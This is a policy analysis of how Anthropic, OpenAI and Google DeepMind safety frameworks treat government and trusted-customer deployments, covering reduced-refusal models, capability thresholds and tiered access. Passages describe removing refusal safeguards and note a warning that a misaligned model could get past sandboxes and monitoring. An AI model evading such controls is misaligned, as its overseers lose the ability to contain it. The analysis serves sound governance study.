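Anthropic also publishes a constitution, separate from its safety framework, that describes the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. This document matters here because it helps outsiders predict what Claude will agree to do. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers only "mainline, general-access Claude models". Anthropic says it has some models for specialised uses that "don't fully fit this constitution", and that it will keep evaluating how such models can best meet the document's core objectives.

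Claude Gov is not a general-access model, so the constitution was not written for it. The scope passage refers to specialised models of any kind. It does not mention the military or specify which parts of the constitution these models depart from. Some commentators have described it more specifically, as a military exception. BISI's *Claude's New Constitution*, an analysis by a British research institute, refers to an acknowledgement that military applications may use different training documents, and eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'* mentions a "military deployment exception".

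A model outside the constitution's scope may still behave mostly like a commercial Claude model. The Sonnet 4.5 version of Claude Gov began as a commercial model, and the audit found that most of its character measures had changed only slightly. But outsiders cannot assume that Claude Gov follows any particular rule in the constitution, and Anthropic does not appear to have published an alternative document for government models.

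The gap could also affect Anthropic's internal checks. As part of its response to AI that can automate research, the company plans to have AI systems review its development records for training that is "out of line with the public Constitution". If Anthropic trains a government model to depart from the constitution, reviewers will need another standard to distinguish an approved departure from a mistake or sabotage.

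### Government versions from other developers

OpenAI, Google and xAI also have agreements with the Pentagon, but none appears to have published an assessment of a government model comparable to Anthropic's short account of Claude Gov. An agreement alone is not enough to tell whether an agency gets a specially trained model or the commercial one on a different network.

That distinction affects which trigger is relevant. For an unmodified model on a classified network, the main question is whether the safeguards work there. If OpenAI has trained the model on intelligence material, the model's capabilities may have changed too. Without knowing what the agency received, outsiders cannot tell which reports OpenAI should have updated.

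### An example: fine-tuning a model to refuse less

Suppose a developer's public model is above the developer's biological capability threshold and refuses 95 of 100 dangerous biology requests in a test. The developer then fine-tunes a version for an intelligence agency, and that version refuses only 40 of the same requests. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model's safeguards can weaken while its capability remains.

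The developer's measure of capability should stay about the same, because the developer already tests what the model can do when it does not refuse. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to test models without safety mechanisms such as harmlessness training, on the assumption that attackers might bypass them or steal the model. OpenAI likewise tests a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals".

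For example, in one Anthropic trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Anthropic reported that people with access to Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. Fine-tuning Opus 4 to refuse less and repeating the trial should have produced roughly the same result, because the participants with Opus 4 had already used a version without safeguards. The fine-tuning would, however, change how much of that help a user could get from the deployed model.

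Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the lower refusal rate would not have required new capability tests unless six months of improvements had accumulated or the Responsible Scaling Officer had asked for them. But the government version would still have needed ASL-3 protections. These required Anthropic to build several layers of defence against misuse, and the company gave refusals as an example. With that layer weakened, Anthropic could have relied on the policy's provision for trusted users, which required equivalent assurance from other controls.

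Anthropic would not necessarily have written a new Safeguards Report for the agency's model. The policy required a report for each set of safeguards, not for each model, so an existing report might have covered the arrangement. If the company could not show that the safeguards were sufficient, it had to restrict deployment.

Under **Anthropic's version 3.4**, the change again triggers no capability assessment, and Anthropic no longer has a general duty to prove that substitute controls are equivalent. The most relevant remaining duty applies when a Risk Report has described a protection. Anthropic must then either follow that description or track and report noteworthy deviations. It should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

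The February 2026 report already describes a Claude Gov model with fewer refusals and no required classifiers. Anthropic could plausibly argue that another government version on the same terms matches its published practice, so there is no deviation to report. The agency's version would be a noteworthy deviation if the previous report had instead described firm refusals for every model above the threshold.

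Disclosure under this duty can also come long after the change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic revealed in its August 2026 Risk Report that it had run the chats without the filters for eleven months. The case did not involve a government model, but it shows that protections can be missing for a long time even when nobody has made the model more capable.

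**OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.** The presumption in favour of fine-tuned models does not apply, because the original model is above the High threshold. The existing Capabilities Report could remain valid, but the Safeguards Report probably could not if it relied on the model's refusals. For each safeguard, OpenAI has to choose a measure of effectiveness and a required level. A fall from 95 refusals to 40 would be hard to reconcile with a standard set for the public model.

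The framework is better read as requiring OpenAI to update the Safeguards Report, even if its case rested on the trustworthiness of the agency's users. OpenAI could object that it had changed the model and not its "deployment conditions", since the framework's examples of such changes don't include training a model to refuse less. But these are only examples, and the framework's general rule also covers updated deployments whose risks no existing report addresses.

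The public might never see OpenAI's findings on a model released to one agency. OpenAI promises to publish its findings for "major deployments", with redactions where necessary, and such a release might not qualify.

The duties would be broader if the agency could fine-tune the model itself. Enabling fine-tuning is one of OpenAI's examples of a significant change, and the company's capability tests should reflect the access users will have. If an agency trained the model on specialised weapons data that the developer had never seen, the original capability results might no longer be reliable, and reassessing only the safeguards would not be enough.

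## Whether capability thresholds count a state as a source of harm

Developers set every misuse threshold on the assumption that someone wants to use the model to do harm, such as a student with a grudge, a criminal gang, a terrorist group or a foreign weapons programme. If they worry only about amateurs and terrorists, they can argue that their thresholds are barely relevant to a model for their own country's armed forces.

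Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention states mostly as possible thieves of model weights, and OpenAI's thresholds do not mention states. None of the three companies names its own government as a possible source of harm. Anthropic comes closest, in a recommendation to the whole industry that the company does not promise to follow on its own.

### The wrongdoer as a measure of ability

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with basic relevant training, in making a known weapon. The novice is a way of measuring the model, so a model that can help a novice that much is above the threshold for every customer, even if it is sold only to experts.

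A threshold about novices can apply to a model that no novice will ever use. But the wrongdoer matters when a company chooses safeguards, because it has to decide whom they must stop, so the safeguards for that model may differ from those for the public product.

### The state in Anthropic's policy

On 31 March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for harm by states in version 2.1 of its policy. The policy already had a threshold for models that help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The new one covered models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons work of "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams, for example by designing new weapons, speeding up existing processes or removing technical barriers.

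Anthropic expected a model at this level to need ASL-4 protections, which were one step above the strictest it had defined and which it planned to describe later. The ASL-3 protections for the lower threshold were meant to guard only against non-state adversaries. Under a separate threshold, for models that dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic called for at least enough security to prevent theft by state-level attackers.

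The 2025 wording did not limit the weapons threshold to hostile or foreign states, so a friendly country's programme would have fit the description as well as an enemy's. The United States would have fit it badly, because its programmes are more than "moderately resourced". But Anthropic used the state programme to measure a model's ability, as OpenAI used a novice. Anthropic had promised to define the safeguards before it deployed any model that reached the threshold, with no exception for a model that only a US agency would use.

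Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, Version 3.0, removed the references to state programmes. It referred instead to "threat actors", giving "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example, and to weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. It also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the thresholds.

Anthropic revised the wording again in May, and version 3.4 keeps that revision. A model now reaches the threshold if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is the main barrier to making new chemical or biological weapons. With such a model, a well-resourced team could do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top universities. Some state programmes would match that description, but a large state can usually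 hire the specialists, so it may not face the barrier that the threshold describes.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained the reasons for it in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), speaking for himself rather than for Anthropic. People at the company generally understood the old thresholds to require protecting model weights from state-backed programmes, and perhaps also making models resistant to jailbreaks by those programmes. The company's leaders thought models might well reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or deploying models only in very limited settings. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were still below the thresholds.

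His explanation is about states as attackers rather than customers, so the rewrite does not seem intended to benefit defence buyers. It still removed the only threshold in Anthropic's policy that named a state as the user who would do harm.

### Top-tier states and the balance of power

Version 3.4 mentions states again under the threshold for automated research. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose models reach this threshold make a strong argument that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument has to cover harm through both the developer's products and stolen weights.

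The United States is a top-tier state in any ordinary sense, and the passage makes no exception for it. Anthropic does say that actors bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not count as threats to each other's weights. But that allowance covers only theft of the weights, not use of the model, and it depends on accepting rules rather than on nationality. Analysts at a US intelligence agency therefore seem to be among the users a developer should consider.

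This passage is the closest any of the three companies comes to treating its own government as a possible source of harm, but it is a weak commitment. It appears in the column of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following. It also concerns use through "product surfaces", a term the policy doesn't define, so it might not cover a model that an agency runs on its own classified network.

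The threshold covers AI that could automate the work of large research teams in fields where fast progress might threaten international security or rapidly disrupt "the global balance of power". Anthropic gives weapons development as one example. If the US military used Claude to get far ahead of every rival in weapons design, this wording would apply as well as it would to a Chinese breakthrough.

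For now, though, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. It considers that field easier to assess and closer to the models' current strengths, and it expects progress there to lead quickly to the other threats. This is a sensible priority for a company with limited staff, but it means Anthropic has no separate test for the example closest to a defence customer's work.

In the policy's passage on sabotage by misaligned AI within government, the model does the harm and the government is more likely to be the victim.

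### OpenAI's novices, experts and "unilateral actors"

At the High level in biology and chemistry, OpenAI is concerned about more frequent terrorist attacks by non-state actors using known weapons. At the Critical level, a model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process of making a biological weapon without human help. The expert could work for a state, but OpenAI does not mention this possibility.

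The cybersecurity thresholds describe what the model can do without specifying who is using it. For the Critical level, OpenAI warns of catastrophe from "unilateral actors" who hack military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure, but it does not define the phrase. Read literally, it would include a government acting alone, though OpenAI more likely meant anyone who could now do such damage without much help from others.

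OpenAI's rules for choosing which risks to track also draw attention away from powerful states. One condition is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that the same kind of actor could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. Harm by a terrorist group that gains the skills of a large hacking unit easily meets this condition. An intelligence agency already has such a unit, so OpenAI would have to show that the model let the agency work on a new scale or far more cheaply. That may well be true of the strongest models, but it is harder to establish than a novice's sudden gain.

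In its compliance document, OpenAI ties its middle level of cyber risk to help for "small organizations". Its levels for biological weapons refer to novices and experts.

### Google DeepMind's thresholds and small private releases

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers help for "low to medium resourced actors", which leaves out the governments best able to build such weapons. The level for cyberattacks does not specify a type of attacker.

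Google DeepMind mentions states only when it considers theft. It acknowledges that "well-resourced state actors" might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but it recommends security aimed at insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It reasons that automated defences and society's ability to adapt would limit the damage from a theft, and that stronger security would hold back innovation. The company recommends much stronger security for a model that can fully automate AI research.

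Google DeepMind counts any release to an entity outside Google as an external deployment, so releasing a model to an intelligence agency qualifies. But in its glossary, it classifies "small scale and private releases" to particular outside organisations as low-risk deployments. For these, the company may skip the assessment of dangerous capabilities if the responsible governance body accepts the remaining risk. It may skip the assessment even if the model has reached a threshold, but if that threshold is a Critical Capability Level, it still needs a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable.

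The company's example is a small number of trusted testers, but a release to one hacking unit inside an intelligence agency would fit the same definition. The size of a release is a reasonable guide to risk when the concern is a few terrorists among a product's millions of users, but a poor one when the only user has skilled staff, chosen targets and the authority to attack them.

| Framework | Who receives dangerous help | How states appear | The developer's own staff |
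|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | People with basic technical training; moderately resourced state programmes | As makers of weapons and thieves of weights | Sophisticated insiders are outside the ASL-3 security standard |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | People with basic technical training; well-resourced teams | As backers of dangerous users, as thieves, and as a setting for misaligned AI | Even the chief executive, in an industry-wide recommendation |
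| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Novices, experts and "unilateral actors" | Not in the thresholds | Malicious insiders, for models at the Critical level |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Low to medium resourced actors; no named actor for cyberattacks | As thieves interested in cyber models | Background checks and access limits are considered enough |

### Concentration of power

A model could also do harm by helping a leader, an agency or a company gain power that courts, voters and rivals can no longer check. No threshold in the three frameworks directly covers this risk. It is also missing from the areas where the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees agreement among developers, which its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists as weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour.

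Anthropic's reference to the global balance of power is about relations between states. A government could use AI to entrench itself at home without changing that balance. Google DeepMind mentions "structural risks" that advanced AI research might heighten, but its glossary does not define them.

OpenAI's first framework had a threshold more relevant to harm by a state. As Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, it rated a model Critical for persuasion if the model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. A government with such a model could persuade people without arguing fairly. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, explaining that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing because the need for wider solutions does not relieve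 the company of its own part.

OpenAI's definition makes it hard to add political harm back in. OpenAI measures severity in deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, and tracks only harms that are felt immediately or cannot be remedied. A slow loss of political freedom might kill nobody and cause no economic damage that is easy to measure. It could be considered impossible to remedy once complete, but it would still have to meet the severity test.

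Other risk categories partly cover the use of AI to concentrate power. OpenAI's compliance document covers harmful manipulation, and Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Neither company limits these risks to foreign or private manipulators, so a government that manipulates its own citizens would be covered. But both describe their approach as exploratory, and manipulation is only one way to concentrate power. Neither category would cover an agency that used a model to identify the government's critics from intercepted messages.

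Research on government-run AI gives the danger more attention. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers how to make a single state-led project safe, lists disruption of the international balance of power among the main risks because it could trigger military escalation. Other surveys leave the subject out, including *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which acknowledges that military use brings a range of risks but covers only civilian applications.

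### Agencies that want the dangerous ability

A government agency may want to buy a model for the same ability that its developer considers dangerous. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, is an example. Anthropic restricted access to it in April 2026, fearing that people would use it to find security flaws and attack systems. The same month, Axios reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos despite a federal ban on Anthropic's technology. The NSA collects intelligence from foreign communications and carries out cyberattacks on foreign adversaries.

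In early June, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to the NSA to help it use Claude Mythos. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, presented this as the NSA using the model in attacks. Sizov (2026), in *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях*, a Ukrainian summary of the same report, was more careful and said it was unclear whether the agency was using the engineers or the model in hacking operations. The reports are therefore good evidence that the NSA wanted the model, but weaker evidence that it has used the model to attack anyone.

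Government testers also used Mythos for defence. A US official said the model had found flaws in classified government systems during a planned test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). On the same day, 24 June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some NSA staff could no longer use a later version of the model.

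These uses resemble what the companies describe as dangerous. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic listed "cyber operations" as an ability that needed more investigation. Its examples were finding chains of unknown software flaws, writing complex malware, and running large network intrusions that are hard to detect. Much of that list also describes the work of agencies that break into foreign networks. Anthropic never turned the entry into a threshold, and version 3.4 has none for cyberattacks. OpenAI places a model at its High level if it automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally useful flaws.

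OpenAI has no capability threshold for nuclear weapons. It keeps the subject under research because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, and it plans to raise its safeguards in consultation with "appropriate US government actors" if a model becomes able to help with such weapons. OpenAI names no agency, but the Department of Energy, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, is an obvious candidate. OpenAI describes the danger as a model that speeds up work on a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". A government with an acknowledged arsenal has little need to hide that work, so the US government enters the framework as an adviser.

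The reports about Mythos concern hacking and do not show that any agency wants help with biological weapons, which an international convention forbids states to develop. A developer would therefore find it harder to justify weaker safeguards in biology by citing a customer's mission, although defensive research might need some of the same knowledge.

### The argument that a trusted customer removes the danger

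A developer that wants to supply such a model could reason as follows:

1. The ability is dangerous because the wrong people could use it to cause severe harm.
2. A lawful agency of the developer's own government is not the wrong people.
3. Only that agency will use this copy of the model.
4. The danger behind the threshold is therefore absent, and its safeguards are unnecessary.

One possible argument for safety that OpenAI accepts is that the people with access "are not going to use it" in a way that risks severe harm under the company's threat model. If the concern is that novices will build biological weapons, giving access to a few vetted analysts adds very little risk.

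Anthropic reasoned similarly about its own staff in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. It reasoned that the risk from biological weapons at that level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that the few employees who might steal one added little to that risk. By the same logic, a small group of cleared officials would also add little. The reasoning gets weaker as the group grows, and Anthropic has been willing to offer Claude Gov to as many cleared users as it has capacity for. It is also weaker for cyberattacks, because one skilled team may be enough to cause the harm.

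Even where the argument for trusting the customer succeeds, the threshold still applies, because the text has no exception for trusted customers. OpenAI would still have to explain in a Safeguards Report why it trusts the users.

An agency's legal status is also not enough to show that it is not "the wrong people". An armed force may lawfully set out to cause severe harm to an enemy. A cyberattack that shut down a country's power grid could kill thousands of people. OpenAI can say that it trusts the attackers not to cause severe harm only if its threat model leaves out harm that a government causes on purpose. The biological thresholds leave it out more or less openly, by concentrating on terrorists. Whether government cyberattacks are left out depends on whether an authorised military operation is "malicious", which OpenAI does not address.

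The frameworks also contain no test for which governments deserve trust. A US developer might trust Britain, hesitate over a Gulf monarchy and refuse Russia, but it would have to base those decisions on something other than the frameworks. Its judgement may also go out of date, because a government can change at the next election while the model stays on the agency's servers.

### Theft, leaks, misalignment and unlawful orders

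Model weights on an intelligence agency's network would interest rival states, and every extra copy gives their spies another target. Trust in the agency cannot replace security, because a thief would not be bound by the agency's good intentions. OpenAI requires security controls for a model at the High level during development, before the model has any customers.

However, the agency may guard the weights better than the developer could. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. Karnofsky quotes RAND's judgement that its highest level of security is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A classified network could therefore be the safest place available for a dangerous model. The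 developer would still have to check, because a network built to keep documents secret may not be designed to protect model weights.

The model's outputs can also leak. If an agency uses the model to write an attack on common software, anyone who obtains the attack can use it without access to the model. Securing the weights doesn't prevent this, nor does vetting the analysts if the attack escapes after they have used it on a target.

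The argument fails most clearly on misalignment, because that danger comes from the model and is no less likely when the user is an honest analyst with a security clearance. OpenAI warns that a model with High cyber abilities and long-range autonomy might get past the technical systems that constrain it, such as sandboxes and monitoring.

Government work may even increase the danger. Anthropic's list is headed "capability or usage threshold", and its entry on misalignment depends partly on how a system is used. The entry covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, along with some ability to act autonomously and conceal their actions. An agency that gives a model access to more secret files and lets it make more decisions moves it closer to that threshold, even if the model does not change.

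Unlawful orders are harder to classify. An official at a lawful agency can order staff to spy on a political opponent. Refusals and monitoring might catch such an order, so removing them for a trusted agency also removes a check on the people who run it. But most such orders would not cross a capability threshold. Illegal surveillance can ruin lives without causing the deaths or losses that OpenAI counts, and in that case the limits have to come from the usage policy, the contract or the law.

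In addressing catastrophic harm, Anthropic considers abuse by an organisation's leaders only within AI companies. It recommends that, once AI can automate research, controls should be strong enough to stop even a developer's chief executive from getting around the company's internal rules on use. It makes no equivalent recommendation for a general or the head of an intelligence agency.

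## Reduced safeguards for trusted users

Anthropic and OpenAI both openly allow customers they trust to receive models with fewer protections than the public gets. Until February 2026, Anthropic had to show that other controls made up for the ones it removed, but its current policy no longer requires this. OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is low enough, and it accepts trust in the users as a reason to conclude that it is.

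### The clauses on trusted users

The ASL-3 deployment standard in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to set criteria for when it might give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards. Anthropic then had to demonstrate that alternative controls would provide "equivalent levels of assurance". The policy's five examples of such controls were user vetting, secure access, monitoring, log retention and incident response. Anthropic could use a "sufficient combination" rather than all five. The clause did not mention governments, and could have covered a vaccine laboratory as well as an intelligence agency.

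The alternative controls had to match the ASL-3 deployment standard, which was meant to withstand persistent attempts to misuse a particular dangerous ability. In practice, the standard applied to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because the policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic therefore needed equivalent controls before it switched off its biology classifiers for a customer, but the policy did not strictly require them for making a model refuse fewer hacking requests. For cyber operations, Anthropic had promised only to consider tiered access.

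In version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic lists classifier exemptions for trusted users among the protections it will maintain, so these exemptions are now part of its safeguards rather than departures from them. The company promises to keep its measures as a whole at least as robust over time, but does not promise to offset each exemption with another measure.

The closest substitute for the old test is one of Anthropic's recommendations to the industry. A developer should make a strong argument that its products will not make individuals and relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee it. A cleared analyst with an exemption is an individual user, so the argument would have to cover that analyst too. However, the argument could rest on low overall risk, without comparing the removed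 classifier with whatever replaced it.

OpenAI's framework gives trust a larger role. It lets the company argue that malicious users will not cause severe harm because the model reliably refuses to help them, because monitoring catches them in time, or because the people with access will not misuse the model. OpenAI calls the last of these "trust-based access". It needs only one of these arguments for each plausible route to harm, so trust alone could in principle be enough.

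The examples of trust-based safeguards in OpenAI's framework include identity checks, established customer relationships, and measures to stop banned users from returning under new names. OpenAI can also write a special usage policy for trusted customers, or vary the terms of access, such as whether a customer may fine-tune the model or hold its weights.

OpenAI gives only one example of how to test whether such trust is justified, which is to widen access gradually while monitoring carefully for abuse. A developer that cannot monitor a customer therefore lacks the main evidence that its trust is justified. OpenAI describes its examples as illustrative, and they cover models at the High level but not the Critical level.

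*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, objects that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment. This is a fair criticism of the trust argument in particular, because OpenAI has to choose a measure of effectiveness for each safeguard, but the framework does not indicate how certain it must be about a customer's intentions.

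The deployment provisions of Google DeepMind's framework discussed above include no comparable clause for trusted users. The closest is the allowance for small private releases.

### Daybreak and what each tier removes

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme is an example of trusted access. It began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks, and in April OpenAI added tiers for people willing to prove they were cybersecurity defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. By September the programme, now called Daybreak Access, had about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including defence organisations and law enforcement agencies, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*.

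Since August, the programme has had two tiers, which OpenAI introduced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI had trained the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, then its main model, to refuse some hacking requests, and separate systems screened what users asked. Daybreak Blue removed the screening. Daybreak Red gave customers a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to be better at some kinds of attack.

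OpenAI tested how often each version completed requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or linking several software flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. In one example, only GPT-5.6-Cyber helped a user who asked for a tool to get around the password protection on a Mac and decrypt the browser's cookies.

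Blue therefore makes ordinary defensive work easier but hardly changes a customer's access to the most dangerous capabilities. Most of the risk comes from decisions about who gets Red. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber at the High level, below Critical, and acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and misalignment.

The table shows the tiers as they stood in November 2026, based on the programme's help page from OpenAI.

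| Access | Who can get it | What changes | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Nothing | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on several general models, including GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, after stronger verification | Fewer refusals on more general models; access to GPT-5.6-Cyber | Fewer refusals |
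| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval for this model | Access to a newer specialist model with fewer refusals | As for Red |

Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they want to do. OpenAI considers their identity, the risks, the intended use and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Individuals who want Blue must also verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Approved customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass on their access.

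Some safeguards remain even in Red. Refusals are reduced only after the customer turns that setting on. An organisation approved for GPT-6 Cyber must connect from a listed internet address. If OpenAI has agreed to retain none of its data, the organisation must also set up Private Safety Processing, which presumably keeps some safety checks running. These conditions suggest that OpenAI relies on other safeguards as well as vetting, even for customers it has approved twice.

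OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the programme's checks will not prevent all misuse. These checks work alongside the company's other safeguards, so their record in the commercial service is poor evidence of how well they would work without those safeguards.

### Government members of the programme

Most applicants have no guarantee of access, even with a commercial contract. However, OpenAI announced in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (10 September 2026) that it would approve every verified US federal, state, local and tribal government entity for Daybreak Blue, at half the usual price. These entities can also request Red.

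Being part of a US government is therefore enough to qualify for Blue. OpenAI verifies the entity, not the trustworthiness of everyone who works there. Under the programme's terms, the customer decides which of its staff have a valid need for access and takes responsibility for what they do. OpenAI's wider offer covers a public-sector workforce of about 23 million people, though only some would have any reason to use Daybreak.

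This approach is defensible for Blue because that tier unlocks very little of the most dangerous help, but it would be much harder to defend for Red. In its April 2026 plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI proposed stricter vetting, security commitments and monitoring for stronger or more permissive models. OpenAI has not offered automatic approval for Red, which would contradict that proposal.

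By 8 July, OpenAI had also set up partnerships under Trusted Access for Cyber with the allied governments of Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, and with EU institutions such as the cybersecurity agency ENISA. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) lists Britain separately, as a partner in cybersecurity, testing and evaluation. The statement does not describe how OpenAI chose these governments or which of their agencies have access.

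Government members must accept extra terms in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, which forms part of the customer's contract. Approved users may do only lawful, authorised defensive work for an approved government mission, a government's own systems, or infrastructure that a government has identified as needing protection. The terms forbid "offensive operations", along with unauthorised access, malware deployment, data theft and sabotage. Contractors may use the access only for the same approved work.

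A military unit could therefore use Daybreak Red to attack its own network in a test, but not to break into another country's. A government that wants a model for offensive work needs a different agreement. OpenAI may suspend a customer at its sole discretion.

### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra, which reached the Critical level because of its hacking abilities, more gradually. On 1 September, the company announced that a small group of testers would be the first to use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, followed by Daybreak Blue customers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model went to a limited set of Daybreak organisations two days later, with a wider release to paying customers due within days. Fortune (2026) reported that the Daybreak version allowed common defensive tasks, while the most advanced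 functions were limited to certain partners.

OpenAI had promised to involve government agencies in testing Astra before its release. However, it did not name the testers who received the advanced functions in its September announcement, so the announcement does not show that the US government was among them. A government laboratory could also test a model for OpenAI without receiving it for its own agency's work.

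The next step took longer than the announcement suggested. In November, only Red customers could get fewer refusals. Blue customers still had Astra with its standard safeguards, though OpenAI was working on extending the reduced refusals to them. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra had the same restriction. A city government with automatic Blue approval could use Astra, but on the same terms as any business.

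Astra refuses fewer requests from Red organisations, although it is above a threshold for which OpenAI's framework has no published examples of trust-based safeguards. The results OpenAI used to illustrate Astra's skills came from a version with Blue-level permissions, not the public version, so Red customers can presumably use many of the abilities behind the Critical rating. OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework how much that judgement depends on trust in these customers.

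OpenAI still monitors for misaligned behaviour in all external use where Astra operates tools, however trusted the user is.

### GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI has extended the same approach to biology. In June 2026 it announced wider trusted access to GPT-Rosalind for selected US government and allied partners working on public health and biodefence. In its July statement, OpenAI compared this with its cyber programme but did not name the partners, describe the vetting or specify which restrictions it had lifted. The missing details matter because biological research can require the same knowledge as building a weapon. However, trust-based access works best for groups such as a few identified scientists.

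Anthropic used restricted access differently with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It withheld the model from the public and shared it with selected organisations through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Limiting access was the main safeguard, and there was no public version whose safeguards Anthropic could relax for these organisations.

Even so, *OpenAI just released its answer to Claude Mythos* (Bonifield, 2026) reports that a few unauthorised parties gained access. Vetting does not stop people who bypass it, so a model with fewer internal protections needs stronger barriers against unauthorised access.

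Anthropic made this release less than two months after dropping the test of equivalent assurance. That test probably would not have determined whether the release was acceptable, because it did not cover cyberattacks. Anthropic chose which partners to trust, including the NSA, but its framework had no public standard for choosing them or for the controls they had to adopt.

By contrast, OpenAI argued in its April plan against limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners", because attackers would get similar tools anyway and most defenders would be left without them. The plan did not name Anthropic. The argument for broader access is strong for hospitals and water companies, which need help to fix their systems. It is weaker for an offensive military unit, which does not depend on broad access and whose work the programme excludes.

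### Equivalent assurance on an isolated network

Anthropic's old test is still useful because it is more demanding than anything in either company's current framework. Suppose a military cyber unit whose work includes attacks on foreign systems wants a model with fewer refusals on a network cut off from the internet. The table applies the five example controls from version 2.2 to this case, extending the test from weapons to hacking.

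| Control | Who performs it | What the developer can verify | Can it show equivalence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User vetting | The military, through clearances and its choice of operators | The rules for admission, but not the quality of each check | Probably, against rogue individuals |
| Secure access | The military, which runs the network and the building | The set-up on the day of installation, if cleared engineers can inspect it | Yes, against outsiders |
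| Monitoring | The unit or a higher command | Very little without access to records or cleared staff on site | Not without such access |
| Log retention | The military, on its own servers | That logging works at installation | Only that records exist |
| Incident response | The military, with the developer's help if requested | Incidents that the military chooses to report | No, unless the developer can intervene |

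User vetting can replace a lot of technical protection, but how much depends on what counts as equivalent protection. The expected number of successful misuses is the number of users multiplied by the chance that a user tries and the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the public safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts, removing them makes an attempt 20 times as likely to succeed. The risk per user then stays the same only if vetted users are one-twentieth as likely to try as public users.

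If the comparison is with the total risk from the public product, the standard is far easier to meet. A unit of 50 people could add less risk than millions of anonymous users even if the vetting achieved very little. Anthropic never specified which comparison it meant, but it did require equivalent *assurance*, so the company needed both low risk and good evidence of it. A developer that cannot examine a military clearance system has to take part of that evidence on trust, even if the system is excellent.

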